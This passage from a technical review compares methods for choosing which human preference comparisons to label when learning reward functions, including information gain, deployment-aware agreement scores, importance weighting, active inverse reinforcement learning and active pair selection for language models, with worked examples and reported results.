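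Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had produced them. People found the information gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. The researchers also gave each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and proved that the robot should stop asking once no question is worth its penalty.

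In the researchers' model of human choice, a comparison is hard only if the two options have nearly the same reward. If one scientific article is far better than another, the model classifies the comparison as easy, even though a layperson may find it hard. The method also uses no information about deployment.

### Why information gain can waste questions

Choosing comparisons by information gain favours learning about any parameter of the reward, whether or not it will affect a decision. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this wastes questions. Many sets of parameters lead to the same behaviour, so telling them apart doesn't improve it. Some parameters affect only a few unusual trajectories but count as much as the rest. And a parameter that matters in the labelling distribution may not matter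 in deployment.

The same problem exists in ordinary classification. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues write that the standard information gain score "lacks a notion of an input distribution", so it can favour data of little relevance. They measured the information gained about predictions instead of parameters, and found that this made predictions more accurate across a range of datasets and models. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's work in 1992 and applies it to cases where the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

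### Scoring a question by agreement in deployment

Ellis and colleagues developed a version for reward functions. People answer questions about the easy domain, but the learner scores each possible question by how closely the candidate rewards left after the answer would agree about items from the deployment domain. If they would all rank those items the same way, the learner doesn't need to find out which candidate is correct.

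Let f(w, w′) measure the agreement between the rewards with parameters w and w′. Ideally, the learner would maximise agreement with the true reward, but that is unknown. It therefore treats each candidate in turn as the truth, weighted by its probability, and looks for questions that maximise

E[f(w, w′)],

where w and w′ are independent draws from the candidates' probabilities after the answer.

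Computing this directly would mean drawing new samples for every possible question and answer. Ellis and colleagues show that the score of a question Q equals

Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where q runs over the possible answers and the averages use the probabilities before the answer. The learner can therefore draw one set of candidates and use it to score every question. Because the formula includes the probability of each answer, it also discounts questions that people would answer unreliably. Information gain is a special case, in which the logarithm of a candidate's probability after the answer takes the place of f.

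The researchers tried three measures of agreement. The log-likelihood measure takes pairs of deployment items, finds which item would be chosen under one reward, and computes how probable that choice is under the other. EPIC distance compares two reward functions after removing differences, such as potential shaping, that don't change which policy is best. The ρ-projection turns each reward's scores for a set of deployment trajectories into a probability distribution, with more probability on higher-scoring trajectories, and measures the distance between the two distributions.

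The log-likelihood and ρ-projection measures need a representative set of unlabeled deployment items. A developer who has plenty of scientific articles but can't afford to have them judged can easily meet this requirement. It is harder to meet when the items are outputs of a policy that hasn't been trained, because they don't exist yet.

### An invented example: two unknown signs

Suppose a feeding robot's reward is

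a × speed + b × pause,

where the pause is the time between bites. Each of *a* and *b* is either +1 or −1, depending on whether the person prefers more or less of it. The four possible rewards are equally likely. In the simulator both speed and pause vary, but the real arm has only one speed, so rankings in deployment depend only on *b*. Let f be 1 if two rewards rank the deployment items the same way and 0 if they rank them in opposite ways.

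| Question | Information gain | Expected agreement in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| About *a*, always answered correctly | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| About *b*, always answered correctly | 1 bit | 1 |
| About *b*, answered wrongly 5% of the time | 0.71 bits | 0.905 |

An error-free answer to either question reduces the four candidates to two. After a question about *a*, the remaining two have opposite values of *b*, so two random draws from them agree in deployment half the time. After a question about *b*, the remaining two differ only in *a*, so the draws always agree.

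The formula gives the same results. For a question about *b*, two draws are both consistent with a given answer with probability 1/4, and when they are, they always agree. Dividing 1/4 by the answer's probability of 1/2 gives 1/2, and adding the values for the two answers gives 1. For a question about *a*, two draws that are both consistent with a given answer agree only half the time, so the total is 1/2.

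Information gain is the same for both questions when people answer them without error. If people sometimes make mistakes about pauses but never about speed, it is higher for the question about speed, which is useless in deployment. More irrelevant parameters lead to more wasted questions. With ten irrelevant signs and one that matters, all equally easy to ask about, choosing questions by information gain would take six questions on average to reach the one that matters.

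The method can't learn what comparisons in the easy domain don't reveal. Suppose the real reward also depends on a third sign, for how close the spoon comes to the face, and the simulator always uses the same distance. If f is 1 only when two rewards agree on both *b* and the new sign, expected agreement starts at 0.25 and can't rise above 0.5, whatever the robot asks. A developer could tell from the low score that something was missing, but only if the reward model included distance as a feature. In the model aeroplane experiment, none of the features represented the fragility of the propellers, so there would have been no such warning.

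### Three simulated tests

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three settings. A program answered all the questions, choosing according to the true reward about 95% of the time.

| Test | Labelled domain | Deployment domain | Unknown part of the reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 random features | The same features, 10 of them with a different distribution | 15 weights | 50 |
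| Feeding a patient | Simulated Sawyer arm | Simulated Jaco arm | Where the spoon should go | 100 |
| Writing quality | Comments from r/askvet | Comments from r/askphilosophy | 11 weights | 50 |

In the synthetic test, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both beat information gain on both of those measures, and each did best on its own measure. In the feeding test, where the target was one of 20 positions, all three versions beat information gain on all three measures. In the writing test, the reward was a weighted sum of text features such as sentiment, reading level and relevance to the original post. Both versions tested there beat information gain. The log-likelihood version eventually did best even on the ρ-projection measure, perhaps because choosing one question at a time only approximates the best sequence.

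Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. That figure is hard to interpret because the improvement is in measures of agreement between rewards, not in accuracy or successful feeding. They did not train a policy on the learned rewards.

The results also don't show how much of the advantage came from knowing about deployment. In the synthetic test, the ten altered features took values close to −1 or +1 instead of following a bell curve. Their average was still 0 and their variance still about 1, so each feature mattered about as much in deployment as before, and the test had no close equivalent of the irrelevant sign *a*. Some of the advantage may have come from choosing questions with the final measure in mind. Comparing the method with a version that measured agreement on items from the easy domain would separate the two explanations, but the experiments compared it only with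 information gain.

In all three tests, the same reward function applied in both domains. The "preferences" about philosophy comments came from random weights on the same 11 features, not from people who know philosophy. The tests therefore show that a learner can find a shared reward with fewer questions, but they don't test whether people's judgments of easy items follow the same rule as good judgments of hard ones.

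The method also needs a set of candidate rewards small enough to sample. This is practical with 15 weights but not with the billions of parameters in a large reward model. Ellis and colleagues leave neural networks for later work.

### Reweighting the labels

If the labels already exist, developers can change how much each one counts. Importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed for this purpose in 2000, multiplies each item's training loss by

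weight = probability of the item in deployment / probability of the item in labelling.

Reweighting assumes that the right label for a given comparison is the same in both settings and only the mix of comparisons changes. The table gives the weights for the earlier example, in which the more accurate response was also the more polished one in 95 of 100 easy pairs but only 40 of 100 hard ones.

| Easy pairs | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
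|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate answer is more polished | 95 | 40/95 = 0.42 | 40 |
| More accurate answer is less polished | 5 | 60/5 = 12 | 60 |

After weighting, the polish model ranks only 40% of the easy pairs correctly, the same as on hard pairs, so training would strongly favour the accuracy model. But five labels provide most of the evidence, and by a standard formula the weighted set is worth only about 14 equally weighted labels. If the judges wrongly preferred the more polished answer in three of those five pairs, each mistake would count 12 times, and the polish model would match 76 of the 100 weighted labels while the accuracy model matched 64. Without weights, the two models would differ by only one label.

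Developers would also have to know the weights, which depend on how often polish and accuracy disagree among hard pairs. Counting those disagreements requires knowing which hard answers are accurate, which is the original problem. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly.

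Weighting fails completely in the cup example because the simulator never produces a dropped cup. The formula divides by zero, and there is no label to give more weight to. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the reward error in deployment by the error on the training distribution times a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. The bound requires overlap, meaning that the policy never produces anything that had zero probability in training.

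Developers do know the weights in one common case, when the policy has changed during training and they still have the version that produced the labelled answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weighted each labelled pair by how much more probable it was under the new policy than under the old one. They retrained the reward model on the same labels with these weights, continued training the policy, and repeated the process. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

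The weighting may explain little of this gain. Language models give every possible text some probability, so the weights always exist, but they can be enormous. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so raising the largest weight from 1 to 12 would require 144 times as many labels for the same guarantee. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

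Another option is to adapt the reward model to new outputs without weighting. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does this with responses from the current policy during training, and reports that the policy learned faster. Like weighting, this requires examples of the outputs the reward model will score.

### Choosing the dynamics for demonstrations

A developer who collects demonstrations can choose the environment where the expert performs the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that demonstrations under different enough dynamics produce a reward that transfers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which dynamics to use when each demonstration is expensive.

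Their method starts by using each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how much a demonstration in each environment would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward, and picks the environment that would reduce it most. In the cup example, suppose a developer has ten simulators that differ only in the colour of the table and one in which cups can slip. Taking turns would use the slippery simulator for only one demonstration in eleven. The active method should soon use it more often, because the other ten are equivalent.

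Villin and colleagues prove that, after the opening phase, the loss in performance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. When the reward is used under new dynamics, any aspect of it that none of the available environments reveals causes an additional loss, and more demonstrations can't reduce this additional loss.

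One experiment used 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version without the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another.

They also tested transfer to 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments. The table gives the largest loss in performance, multiplied by 100. The environments in an evenly varied set all differ from each other to a similar degree, while an unevenly varied set mixes similar and very different ones.

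| Choice of dynamics | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active after an opening phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments were evenly varied, using all of them gave nearly all of the benefit. Actively choosing environments made a substantial difference only when some were redundant.

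The method can be used without knowing which dynamics will occur in deployment, because it is designed to do well across the whole available set. But that set has to include the dynamics that matter in deployment, so someone still has to realise that cups might slip. The experiments were also limited to small environments, with at most 49 states, and to rewards that were weighted sums of known features.

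### Choosing pairs for language models

Recent methods for language models mostly choose comparisons from a fixed pool of answer pairs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to rank every pair in the pool correctly. They criticise two standard designs for not accounting for this aim: D-optimal design, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the parameters, and G-optimal design, which reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair.

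Suppose the learner is confident that one answer's score exceeds another's by 2 to 6 points, and that for a second pair the difference is between −0.3 and 0.5. The first range is wider, but only the second pair's ranking is still uncertain. A G-optimal design would select the first pair for labeling. Zhao and Jun's design would select the second, because it divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its score difference and so gives priority to near-ties. In their experiments on real preference data, this improved both accuracy and best-of-n selection for a given number of labels.

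People are also least reliable at judging near-ties. If one answer scores 0.2 points higher than another, the Bradley–Terry model gives it only a 55% chance of being chosen. A developer who asked only about that pair would need about 270 judgments for a 95% chance that the majority is right. The reward model can learn about the pair from similar ones, which reduces that number. But when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers, confusing two nearly equal ones does little harm.

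Zhao and Jun assume that people can label the pairs the reward model has to rank. If the pool contains only easy pairs, the method will focus on settling close comparisons among them, whether or not these matter for hard pairs. A natural way to combine the two ideas would be to ask people about easy pairs but measure success on an unlabelled pool of hard ones, which is close to what Ellis and colleagues do.

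*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection helps with modern language models. In each cycle, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, an AI judge compared some of them, and the policy trained on the results. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward, which is almost the opposite of choosing near-ties. It had no consistent advantage in win rate over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

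Active selection made training more stable in some cases. With Gemma-2B and one of the judges, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.55 points on average, and results varied widely between runs. Active selection left accuracy unchanged. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because they come from the current policy and so resemble what it needs to learn from. If so, the result may not carry over to easy-to-hard generalization, where the available pairs do not resemble the hard cases where the reward will be used. The researchers also tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method's extra computing time would matter less if specialists supplied the labels, because each question saved would be worth far more.

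Choosing which comparisons to label can also make judges' biases more harmful, because errors that cancel out in the original mix may not cancel out among the chosen comparisons. For example, a judge might favour long answers on some topics and short ones on others, with no overall effect on the reward. If the selection rule picks mostly comparisons from the first group of topics, the reward model will learn to prefer long answers. Choosing comparisons for their relevance to deployment carries the same risk, because it also concentrates the labels on certain kinds of comparison.

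### Waiting until deployment to ask

Developers don't have to predict the deployment distribution if the system can ask questions while it is in use. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks a person to choose between two possible next actions, but only if it expects the answer to improve its actions by more than a set threshold. The robot doesn't need retraining after each answer because it has already learned how to act under many possible rewards, and only has to update how likely each one is.

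In a driving simulation, the possible rewards differed in the preferred lane, speed and distance from the car ahead. With fewer questions, the method scored higher than asking at random or asking when the robot was most uncertain. It requires training tasks that include something close to what the person wants, and a person who can answer on the spot. A passenger can easily say whether to change lanes, but a layperson who couldn't judge a legal opinion during training still won't be able to in deployment.
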